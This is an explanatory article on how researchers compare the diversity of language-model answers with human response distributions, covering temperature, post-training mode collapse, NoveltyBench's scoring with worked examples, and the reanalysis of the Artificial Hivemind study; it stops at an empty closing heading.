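# Human response distributions as baselines for judging language-model output diversity

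## Response distributions and why they need a human comparison

A *response distribution* is the set of answers that a group of people or a language model gives to one question, and how often each answer occurs. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates text in reply to a written request called a prompt. Many studies conclude that language models give a narrower range of answers than people do, which matters to anyone who uses a model to brainstorm, write fiction or stand in for survey respondents. To test this conclusion, researchers need a *human baseline*, a sample of human answers to the same prompt, as a standard for judging the model's answers.

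Suppose a researcher asks fifty people to name a tree, then sends the same request to one model fifty times, each time in a fresh conversation. The two lists might look like this:

| Answer | Fifty people | One model, fifty times |
|---|---|---|
| oak | 16 | 47 |
| pine | 9 | 0 |
| maple | 7 | 2 |
| birch | 4 | 0 |
| willow | 3 | 1 |
| apple | 3 | 0 |
| elm | 2 | 0 |
| cherry | 2 | 0 |
| ash, palm, redwood, spruce | 1 each | 0 |

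These counts are invented, but oak's share is realistic. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), oak made up 31% of people's first answers and 95% of the answers pooled from 105 models. Oak is the most common answer in both lists, but the lists differ in *spread*, or diversity, which is how varied the answers are. The people named twelve different trees and the model named three. Two answers picked at random match about one time in six in the human list and nearly nine times in ten in the model's list.

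Someone who sends the prompt once sees none of this, only "oak", which is a reasonable answer. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, point out that each output is one sample from a distribution that ordinary chat interfaces hide. Their example is "Elara Voss", a name that models repeatedly produce when asked to invent a character. One Elara looks like a fanciful choice, and the repetition only shows after many requests.

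### How one model gives different answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token.

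A setting called *temperature* controls how much the picks favour the leading token. The software divides each score u by the temperature τ before it applies softmax:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/τ)

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with four candidates for the next word after "So long and thanks for". The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At 0.5 they are 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 2 they are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "all" approaches 1. At that limit, the software always chooses the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, the same prompt then yields the same text every time.

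Temperature only enlarges or shrinks the existing differences between scores. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 200 times at temperature 1. It returned 42 in 78% of the calls. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97%. On some related prompts that told the model which probabilities to follow, the top score exceeded the second by more than 14. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, at which the top answer is still more than 1,000 times as likely as the second.

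The fifty runs in the tree example are *independent samples*: every run starts from the same prompt, and no run has access to the others' answers. That differs from asking for fifty trees in one conversation, where the earlier answers are part of the model's input and it can avoid repeating them. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) drew ten independent samples per prompt at temperature 1 for *NOVELTYBENCH*, a benchmark for the variety of model answers. They noted that most commercial interfaces default to settings that produce less variety. Researchers also can't be sure of getting the temperature they request. When Parikh requested temperature 0, 47 of the 105 models, as their providers served them, showed no change in spread. A measured spread therefore describes a *model-condition*, meaning one model under a fixed prompt, temperature and sampling procedure. It may not carry over to the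 same model under other settings.

### Post-training and mode collapse

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting *base model* continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces *post-training* as a way to address the limits of training on this objective alone. Post-training usually combines several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

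Models lose much of their output diversity during post-training, though not always at the same stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy after each stage. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. One line of models, fine-tuned on the worked reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at supervised fine-tuning. Another line, trained on broader example data, lost 38% at that stage and a further 23 percentage points in preference optimisation. The two lines ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, respectively. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

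Some of that loss of diversity is desirable, because a base model gives many different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in diversity remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following instructions.

The cause of the narrowing is less settled. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists two proposed causes. One is typicality bias, in which people who rate answers tend to prefer conventional ones, so training on their preferences favours those answers. The other is sharpening, in which training gives more probability to answers that were already likely under the model. Base models are not a neutral starting point either, since Jang and colleagues found that they also failed to reproduce the more complicated distributions in their tests, although the post-trained versions did worse on average.

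Researchers call this narrowing *mode collapse*, after the mode, the most common value in a sample. Many use the term loosely for any model that keeps returning the same few ideas. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define it more strictly. By their definition, a model has collapsed if two of its answers match more often than two answers from the population it is supposed to represent. They divide the first rate by the second, so 1 means equal variety and higher numbers mean the model's answers vary less than the population's. The invented tree lists score above 5.

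Under this definition a model can also err the other way, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion, and they found both errors. On programming problems, their four small models had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 before any fine-tuning on human solutions. On survey questions, three of the same four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The stricter definition is more useful because it requires a second distribution for comparison.

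### When a narrow list is ordinary

When a model is asked repeatedly for a random number from 1 to 100, each number should come up 1% of the time, so its answers can be judged against that standard. The prompt "Name a tree" has no equivalent standard. If a model answers "oak" 47 times out of 50, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often people give the same answer.

Intuition about how much people's answers vary is a weak substitute for human data. Zhang and colleagues write that five people asked for a joke, or for the best book of all time, would very likely give five different answers. That is plausible for jokes, but the same assumption fails when people are asked to name trees. If 31% of people name oak first, there is about an even chance that at least two people in a group of five will do so.

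How much people converge depends heavily on the prompt. Banks and Connell (2022), in *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, had groups of twenty people at a British university name as many members of a category as they could in a minute. They then computed an "openness" score:

openness = 1 − (average number of answers per person / number of different answers in the whole group)

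The score excludes answers that only one person gave. It is near 0 when everybody lists the same things and near 1 when people's lists barely overlap. Months scored 0.02, days of the week 0.05 and trees 0.78. The average person listed 17.85 animals and the group listed 69 different ones, which gives a score of 0.74.

Now take a model that produces seven different answers in fifty runs. If the prompt asked for a day of the week, that is the entire range. If it asked for an animal, seven is about a tenth of what twenty people thought of in a minute. (The openness score describes whole lists, so it doesn't reveal how often people's *first* answers coincide. Everyone knows the same twelve months, and most people might still begin with January.)

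Larger samples also show that diversity depends on the category. Zheng, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, collected lists from 1,011 adults. At least 5% of respondents named each of 48 animals, but only 16 precious stones reached that level. Occasionally, people's answers are less varied than the models'. When asked for a country, 66% of the American students in the norms that Parikh used named the United States first, while the models gave that answer twice in 820 responses.

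A human baseline shows what is ordinary for people, but whether a model should match it depends on the use. The researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed wanted consistent output for facts and varied output for creative writing or synthetic data, and one wanted the distribution to match what people produce.

### The standard tasks

Most of the comparisons use one of four kinds of task, and three of them come from psychology or resemble its tests.

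In *category naming*, respondents name members of a category such as trees or emotions. Psychologists also call this task category production or semantic fluency, and they use it to study how people store concepts in memory. In the full version, people give as many answers as they can in a fixed time, but researchers studying models often ask for only one answer.

In the *alternative uses task*, participants name unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick or a paper clip. Each participant normally gives several.

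In the *divergent association task*, a person names ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible, and a program scores how far apart the words are in meaning. The score measures spread within one answer, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of spread across answers. A model could return the same ten unrelated words on every run and score high each time, even though its response distribution would consist of a single answer.

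*Short stories* are the least structured of the four. A prompt gives an opening or a theme, and people and models write anything from a few sentences to a few pages. Shorter creative requests, such as a metaphor about time, raise the same difficulties to a lesser degree.

Counting rare answers comes from creativity research. By the early 1950s the American psychologist J. P. Guilford and his colleagues were scoring originality partly by how uncommon an answer was among everyone who took the test. "Build a wall" scores low as a use for a brick because nearly everybody writes it. The score depends on who else is in the sample, so the same answer can be original in one group and common in another. Category norms, by contrast, may leave out rare answers. Banks and Connell recorded 5,475 different pairs of category and answer, then dropped those that only one person had produced, leaving 2,445.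 This makes sense when choosing words for a memory test, but using the trimmed list as a human baseline would make people look less varied than they are.

### What every comparison has to settle

Comparing a model with people requires five choices: the sample, the respondent pool, the elicitation condition, the grouping rule and the statistic. The *sample* is the number of answers and their sources, such as one answer from each of fifty people or ten from each of five. The *respondent pool* is the people who supplied the human answers. It can matter a good deal even within one language. The blue tit was the second most common bird in Banks and Connell's British lists, but Zheng and colleagues report that it is absent from the Australian one. The *elicitation condition* is how the researcher asks, including the wording, the time limit, the payment and the number of answers. The *grouping rule*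 decides when two answers count as the same. Banks and Connell treat "couch" and "sofa" as two words for one thing, while Zheng and colleagues count them separately. Stories are harder to group because text has no agreed units of variation. One researcher told Reif and colleagues about a set of stories that had many different plots but all featured a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether that made the stories similar. The *statistic* turns the grouped answers into a number, and the choice of statistic can reverse a result. When Karouzos and colleagues compared Olmo 3 before and after post-training on story prompts, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one line of models, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

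## A complete comparison: NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench scores a model on how many different and useful answers it gives to the same request. Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran it on twenty models in 2025 and concluded that the leading models' answers varied much less than people's. They had to make every choice involved in comparing models with people, and some of the answers they published are short enough to score by hand.

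### The prompts and the human answers

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts in two sets. The authors wrote the 100 prompts in the curated set, which fall into four categories. Randomness prompts ask the model to pick from a set of options, for example by rolling an imaginary 20-sided die. Factual prompts ask for one of many correct facts, such as a capital city in Africa. Creative prompts ask for poems, riddles and stories. Subjective prompts ask for opinions, such as the best car to get in 2023.

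The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Most of those requests don't allow several valid answers, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the ones that do. They labelled 100 prompts by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 85% of them. The selected prompts include a request for a story about a wizard who travels back to his own birth, but also "How can I learn to code?", where it is less clear that a user would want ten different answers.

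NoveltyBench has human answers only for its 100 curated prompts, each answered by all eight authors. The 1,000 WildChat prompts have no human answers for comparison, but a model's headline score is an average over all 1,100 prompts. Both sets also leave out requests on which people tend to agree, because the authors or GPT-4o selected every prompt as likely to get varied answers.

### Functional equivalence

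NoveltyBench groups answers by *functional equivalence*, which means two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Changes of tone, length or phrasing don't count. Whether other changes count depends on the request. Two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent, but two different names are distinct answers when a user asks what to call a horse.

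Twenty models answering 1,100 prompts ten times each produce 220,000 answers, too many to group by hand. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model often used to classify text. It matched the human labels better than standard measures of word overlap and fine-tuned versions of two OpenAI models did.

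The paper reports the classifier's accuracy on the 100 remaining pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix, with the same F1 score of 0.811 in both places. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's "equivalent" labels that were correct with the share of equivalent pairs it found.) On 100 pairs, 21 errors can produce an F1 of 0.811 but 29 errors cannot, so 79% is probably the right figure. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports 79% for the original classifier, and 78% for a different one trained on the same labels. GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse when asked to judge the pairs directly.

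Even at 79% accuracy, the classifier gets about one judgement in five wrong, and each error can add or remove a group. According to the paper's list of contributions, a single author annotated the pairs, so the classifier may have learned largely one person's view of what a user would gain. It also learned only from model-written answers, which can look quite different from human ones. GPT-4o answers the horse question with a sentence or two about the name's "ethereal" qualities, while the human answers are single words such as "Greg".

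### From answers to scores

The first answer to a prompt starts a class, meaning a group of equivalent answers. The software compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class in which the classifier finds a match, and if there is no match it starts a new class. The diversity score is the number of classes after k answers:

distinct_k = |{c₁, c₂, …, c_k}|

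Here cᵢ is the class of the i-th answer, and the bars mean the number of different classes. For ten answers, the score ranges from 1 to 10.

A model could score 10 by producing ten kinds of nonsense, so there is also a score that takes quality into account:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

The sum runs over the k answers. The term newᵢ is 1 if the i-th answer starts a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and uᵢ is the answer's quality from 1 to 10. The user's patience, p, is the chance that someone who has just read an answer will ask for another. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.8, so each answer's weight is 80% of the previous answer's. The fraction at the front keeps the maximum score at 10. As p approaches 0, the score approaches the quality rating of the first answer.

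The quality ratings come from a reward model, a program trained to score answers the way human raters would. Its raw scores have no natural scale, so NoveltyBench maps them to a range of 1 to 10 using GPT-4's ratings of 2,400 other model answers.

### Four prompts by hand

The paper prints all eight human answers to four of the curated prompts, along with five of GPT-4o's. These are the answers without the surrounding sentences:

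| Prompt | Eight authors | GPT-4o, five times |
|---|---|---|
| A name for a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains | Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte, Greg | Silver Mist, Silvermist, Silvermist, Luna Cascade, Luna Mist |
| A winner of the Fields Medal (a prize in mathematics) | Kodaira, Venkatesh, Maynard, Faltings, Mirzakhani, Viazovska, Huh, Mirzakhani | Mirzakhani, Tao, Mirzakhani, Mirzakhani, Mirzakhani |
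| A roll of a 20-sided die | 17, 18, 9, 20, 7, 20, 19, 13 | 14, 17, 15, 17, 13 |
| The best car to get in 2023 | Subaru BRZ, Honda Civic, Toyota Camry, Rivian R1S, Prius, Mazda CX5, Tesla Model Y, Volvo XC90 | Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, all five times |

The Fields Medal prompt is the easiest to score. GPT-4o's first answer, Maryam Mirzakhani, starts class 1. Its second, Terence Tao, is a different person and starts class 2. The remaining three answers belong to class 1, so distinct₅ is 2. The eight people named seven different mathematicians, so their distinct₈ is 7. The larger number of human answers explains only part of the gap, since five picked at random from the eight would contain 4.6 different names on average.

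For utility, suppose that every answer has a quality of 8 (an invented figure). With five answers and p = 0.8, the fraction at the front is 0.2975. GPT-4o gets credit for its first two answers only:

0.2975 × (8 + 0.8 × 8) = 4.28

Five different names would have scored 8, and naming Mirzakhani five times would have scored 2.38. The score also depends on order. If Tao had come last instead of second, it would have been 3.35, because fewer users would have read that far. The human answers score 7.60 at the same quality, since their only repeat comes at the end.

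Scoring the horse names takes more judgement. "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist" are surely one suggestion. GPT-4o scores 3 if "Luna Mist" and "Luna Cascade" count as two suggestions, and 2 if they count as one idea with different endings. The human score is 8 however the names are grouped.

GPT-4o does better at rolling a die than the paper's caption suggests. It gave four different numbers in five attempts, and a fair die would average about 4.5. That count doesn't reflect how close together the numbers were, all between 13 and 17. People's rolls also skewed high, with six of the eight at 13 or above.

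The car prompt has the widest gap, eight classes against one. One of the eight human answers was a 2025 car, which is hard to recommend to a buyer in 2023, but the distinct score counts that answer in full. Zhang and colleagues printed these four prompts to illustrate the problem, so the four don't show how large the gap is across the other 96.

### Results for the models of 2024

Zhang and colleagues collected ten independent answers per prompt from twenty models, most of them released in 2024. NoveltyBench's public leaderboard lists the scores, but its distinct counts appear to be one too high. The leaderboard lists 3.65 for GPT-4o mini, while the documentation for Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the paper's figure as 2.65. Inspect Evals includes its own version of NoveltyBench, which produced 2.62 for the same model in a December 2025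 run. The table below lists each leaderboard count and that count minus one, assuming the same correction applies to every model.

| Model | Distinct, leaderboard | Distinct, less one | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.04 | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.65 | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 2.88 | 3.27 |
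| Gemma 2, 2B | 6.66 | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 4.03 | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7.74 | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.24 | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 3.49 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 4.20 | 3.20 | 3.39 |

With the correction, all nine Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Gemini models gave fewer than three different answers in ten. The correction does not change the ranking.

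The B figures give each model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones in the same family. The count falls at every step up in size in Google's Gemma 2 family. In Meta's Llama 3 family, it falls sharply between 8B and 70B, then rises again at 405B. GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. The pattern therefore has exceptions, and size isn't the only difference between these models, since the Llama models come from three different releases.

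Judging by variety alone also makes the smallest models look better than they are. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest distinct count of the twenty models but a lower utility than GPT-4o, because many of its answers scored poorly on quality. When Zhang and colleagues varied the patience setting, the larger Gemma and Llama models had higher utility than the smaller ones when only the first answer counted, but their utility fell faster as later answers gained weight.

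### Scores since then

Developers have replaced nearly all of these models, and few scores exist for their successors. In August 2025, every entry on NoveltyBench's leaderboard was still dated 27 March 2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compiles many models' creativity scores from several benchmarks, but has none from NoveltyBench for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unknown whether the leading models of 2026 would still give fewer than three distinct answers in ten attempts. On a different test, *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less varied than people on every task tried.

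Most of the newer scores come from researchers who use the benchmark to test ways to make output more diverse. In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran web searches on randomly chosen nouns, connected the results to the user's request and gave the model this material before it answered. The distinct score rose from 2.65 to 3.41 for GPT-4o mini and from 3.09 to 4.48 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. A version of Llama 3.1 trained for diverse output scored 7.35 without such material. Low scores are therefore not inherent to language models, although nobody has shown that the same training would work as well on a much larger model.

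### Asking for a different answer

The direct comparison with people covers three of the twenty models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Each model gave eight answers to each of the 100 curated prompts, to match the eight human answers. Zhang and colleagues collected the models' answers in four ways. They resampled from the same prompt, reworded the prompt each time, or added an instruction that began "You are a producer of unique answers". In the fourth method, *in-context regeneration*, they showed the model all its earlier answers and asked for a different one.

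Rewording and the added instruction helped only a little, but with regeneration all three models roughly matched the human diversity score. The models could evidently produce the other answers but rarely did so in independent samples. A user can get the same benefit by staying in the conversation and asking "what else?", but many people who each ask once will still get much the same suggestion.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro beat the human utility score under regeneration. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the added diversity, but that can't be the whole explanation if diversity only roughly equalled the human level. The quality ratings probably contributed, since a reward model trained on chatbot answers may well rate a courteous sentence about Luna Mist higher than the single word "Jumpy".

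In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) increased variety without showing the model its earlier answers. They prompt the model to write a random string of characters and use it to arrive at one answer. Each run starts with a different string, so answers vary more between independent runs. On NoveltyBench, this method produced more diverse answers than rewording the prompt or raising the temperature, with no loss of quality.

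### Eight colleagues as a lower bound

Zhang and colleagues call their human answers an approximate lower bound on human diversity. All eight respondents worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group should give more varied answers. That is plausible for questions about taste and experience, such as those about cars.

However, the respondents had also built the benchmark. They knew that it measured variety, which gave them a reason to skip the first horse name that came to mind, and doing so would raise the score even if it wasn't deliberate. Specialist knowledge could have a similar effect. The eight computer scientists named seven different Fields medallists, whereas a random sample of adults might give one or two famous names and leave many answers blank. On a question like that, a narrow group can easily give more varied answers than a broad one.

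These effects work in opposite directions, and the study has no answers from outsiders to show which is stronger, so "lower bound" is a guess. The main finding would hold even if the human score were fairly far off. People gave seven or eight different answers on each of the four printed prompts. If outsiders had given only five different answers in eight, they would still be well ahead of GPT-4o mini, which averaged 2.86 in ten on the curated set in the Inspect Evals run. The result for regeneration is more sensitive to error, because "roughly matching" people depends on the exact human score. The models may have surpassed ordinary people if the authors' answers were unusually varied, or fallen short of them if the answers were unusually alike.

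### A crowd or one person

Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about their own standard. It isn't obvious that one model should answer like eight different people. Someone who thinks the Honda Civic is the best car will probably say so every time, and the human sample contains eight different cars because eight people were asked. Consistency is useful in medicine or law, where users need the same reliable answer each time, but on a matter of opinion it means that everyone who asks gets the same view. The researchers leave open whether a model should answer like one person or like a group. They argue that the models they tested did neither, because their answers varied too little to represent a group and too much to resemble one person's.

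## The Artificial Hivemind dispute: similarity measured without human answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of repetitive model output, had no human answers for comparison, whereas NoveltyBench had a small set. The study tested more than 70 language models and concluded that each model repeats itself and that different models give strikingly similar answers. It won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In September 2026, a group of critics published a reanalysis. They got nearly the same similarity scores from newer models but disputed what those scores mean.

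### Real requests and many models

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into ChatGPT. Like NoveltyBench's larger set, it comes from WildChat. One request asks for a short blurb to introduce a religion called The Next Exodus Society, and another asks what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. These requests are closer to everyday use than asking a model to roll an imaginary die, so the results are harder to dismiss as a product of artificial tests.

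The number of models also strengthens the case. If only one model repeated itself, a user who wanted something different could switch to another. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, so they could measure both repetition within a model and similarity across models. Similarity across models also affects developers, some of whom mix the output of several models to get more varied training data, which works poorly if the models all produce much the same thing.

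Infinity-Chat includes 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. These people rated or compared answers that models had written, but were not asked to write their own.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

With so many long answers, Jiang and colleagues could not group them by hand. They used an *embedding model*, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two of these lists, a and b:

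cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ bᵢ²)

The top of the fraction grows when both texts have large values in the same positions, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the numbers' overall size. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0.

Here is an invented example with only three numbers per text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, and the individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.

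| Text | Time | Water | Theft | Similarity to the first text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Time flows like a great river" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.98 |
| "Time is a thief" | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| A police report on a burglary | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The river and thief metaphors are different, but the two texts have a similarity score of 0.69 because both are about time. Most of the dispute is about this effect of a shared topic on similarity scores.

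Jiang and colleagues measured similarity with OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small. A single model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

"Artificial Hivemind" also pooled 1,250 answers to each prompt, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most alike. If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. On average, they came from about eight models.

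The paper's best-known figure plots 1,250 metaphors about time as points on a plane. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### A stricter null comparison

A similarity score of 0.8 is remarkable only if the answers would score lower without the claimed effect. A *null comparison* estimates the similarity to expect in that case. *Artificial Hivemind* used pairs of answers to different prompts as its null comparison. When the critics repeated this measurement, they found a median similarity of about 0.11, and only about one pair in 2,000 scored above 0.8.

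This standard is very easy to beat, because one answer in such a pair might describe the religion and the other the extra oxygen. Two people who both wrote about the religion would also score far above 0.11, just because they shared a subject.

The critics therefore compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They used answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and separated the ideas in two ways. For 50 prompts, a clustering program grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the critics kept only pairs from different clusters. This is partly circular, since the same embeddings define the groups and measure the similarity. For 15 of the prompts, they also had Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, read 100 answers per prompt and assign each answer one core idea, without using embeddings.

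| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | almost none | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs from one model | not reported | 81% | 61% |

Jiang and colleagues measured the last row with min-p sampling, a way of picking tokens that is supposed to increase variety. Their figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high.

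Much of the original gap disappears under the stricter comparison, because two responses to the same request score about 0.7 in similarity even when their ideas differ. A gap remains at 0.8, which the original pairs pass two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. The critics accept that this convergence is real, though smaller than it first appeared.

The remaining ratio is hard to interpret because the two sets of pairs differ in more than one way. Pairs in the last row come from a single model, while most of the different-idea pairs join two different models. The stricter null also leaves out every pair that shares an idea, and people share ideas too. Suppose that 90% of same-idea pairs pass 0.8, that 20% of different-idea pairs do, and that two people choose the same idea 30% of the time. (The 90% and 30% are invented.) Then 41% of human pairs would pass:

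0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

That is also twice the null, for a group of people with ordinary overlap. The different-idea comparison shows that a score of 0.7 means little, but it can't show how similar people's answers would be.

The null may also be too strict. All the answers in it come from models, which may share habits of tone, layout and length that make answers with different ideas score as more similar. The critics found that answers to unrelated prompts had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Shared style therefore adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. Human answers are needed to tell whether it adds something within one topic.

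A single threshold also doesn't work well across all prompts. Across the 15 labelled prompts, the median similarity between answers with different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81. Even within a prompt, cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The finding that the 50 most similar answers come from eight models also lacks a human baseline. The critics calculated that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. If every model were distinct, the 50 most similar answers would be expected to come from just one. Eight lies between these counts, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who had each answered 50 times.

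### How many metaphors for time?

The critics also collected 750 new answers to "Write a metaphor about time" from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had Claude Fable 5 record everything that time was compared to in each of these answers and in 2,150 answers from the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. The supposed second cluster, weaving and tapestries, barely exists, since it appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers.

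The critics describe this as one dominant metaphor with a long tail of rare ones. By one measure the tail looks substantial. The *effective number* of metaphors, meaning the number of equally common ones that would give the same diversity score, was 6.23 for the new answers. But it drops to 1.86 when the count includes only answers that gave a single metaphor. The difference comes from models that replied with a menu of several metaphors for the user to choose from:

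| Type of answer | Answers | Metaphors recorded | River | River's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One metaphor | 617 | 617 | 525 | 85% |
| A menu of several | 132 | 612 | 79 | 13% |
| Both types | 749 | 1,229 | 604 | 49% |

(The remaining answer made a comparison too vague to label.)

Menus, which list several metaphors in one answer, made up less than a fifth of the answers but supplied half of the metaphor mentions. A model that lists five metaphors tends not to repeat itself, so "river" will usually appear only once in the list. Of the 37 distinct metaphors recorded, 26 appeared only in menus. Five of the 15 models produced all the menus. Three Gemini models produced most of them, and the five OpenAI models produced none. In the original answers, one model that tended to brainstorm at length had a similar effect. The effective number is 7.11 with that model and 2.05 without it.

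Someone who receives a menu sees several metaphors, so 6.23 describes the variety that person sees. For comparison with people who each write one metaphor, 1.86 is the better figure. By that measure, the original example is more repetitive than Jiang and colleagues claimed. They reported two clusters, but only one metaphor forms a sizable cluster.

Time is also a favourable example for the critics' argument. They tried twelve topics, and the most common idea accounted for 68% of a sample of answers about time, 72% about change and only 23% about nature.

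### The missing human metaphors

When language models repeatedly compare time to a river, they may simply be reflecting human habit. People have made the comparison since Heraclitus in ancient Greece, and the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson counted time as motion among the basic metaphors of everyday language.

The University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where Jiang is a doctoral student, suggested in its award announcement that ten people asked for a metaphor about time might give ten unique answers. This is a guess, like the one about five people and their jokes. If only 20% of people chose a river, the chance that at least two of the ten did so would still be 62%.

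Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide the closest available human comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, choosing prompts that usually had at least three human answers. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open models and measured similarity with the same OpenAI embedding model Jiang and colleagues used. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people.

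The second and third figures are the fairest pair to compare, since both compare answers from different sources. The gap between them is 0.093, far smaller than a comparison with unrelated prompts would imply, but it still suggests that models are more alike than people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more similar than the human average. The other eight all involved one of two very small models whose output in languages other than English often broke down. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

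The human average is also lower than the 0.70 to 0.72 that the critics found for pairs with different ideas, even though some of the human pairs presumably shared an idea. We would expect this if shared model style had inflated the critics' null, but the prompts differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Length complicates the result because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585, and long, neatly organised replies may resemble each other whatever their ideas. Davey and colleagues therefore cut every answer to 500 characters. With a second embedding model, the gap in similarity between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. This is some evidence against length as the explanation, but the cut compares mostly complete human answers with the openings of model answers, and they did not repeat the check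 for answers from different models. Their results make it likely that models' answers are more alike than people's in these embeddings, but don't show how much of the likeness is in the ideas.

### Can better prompts fix it?

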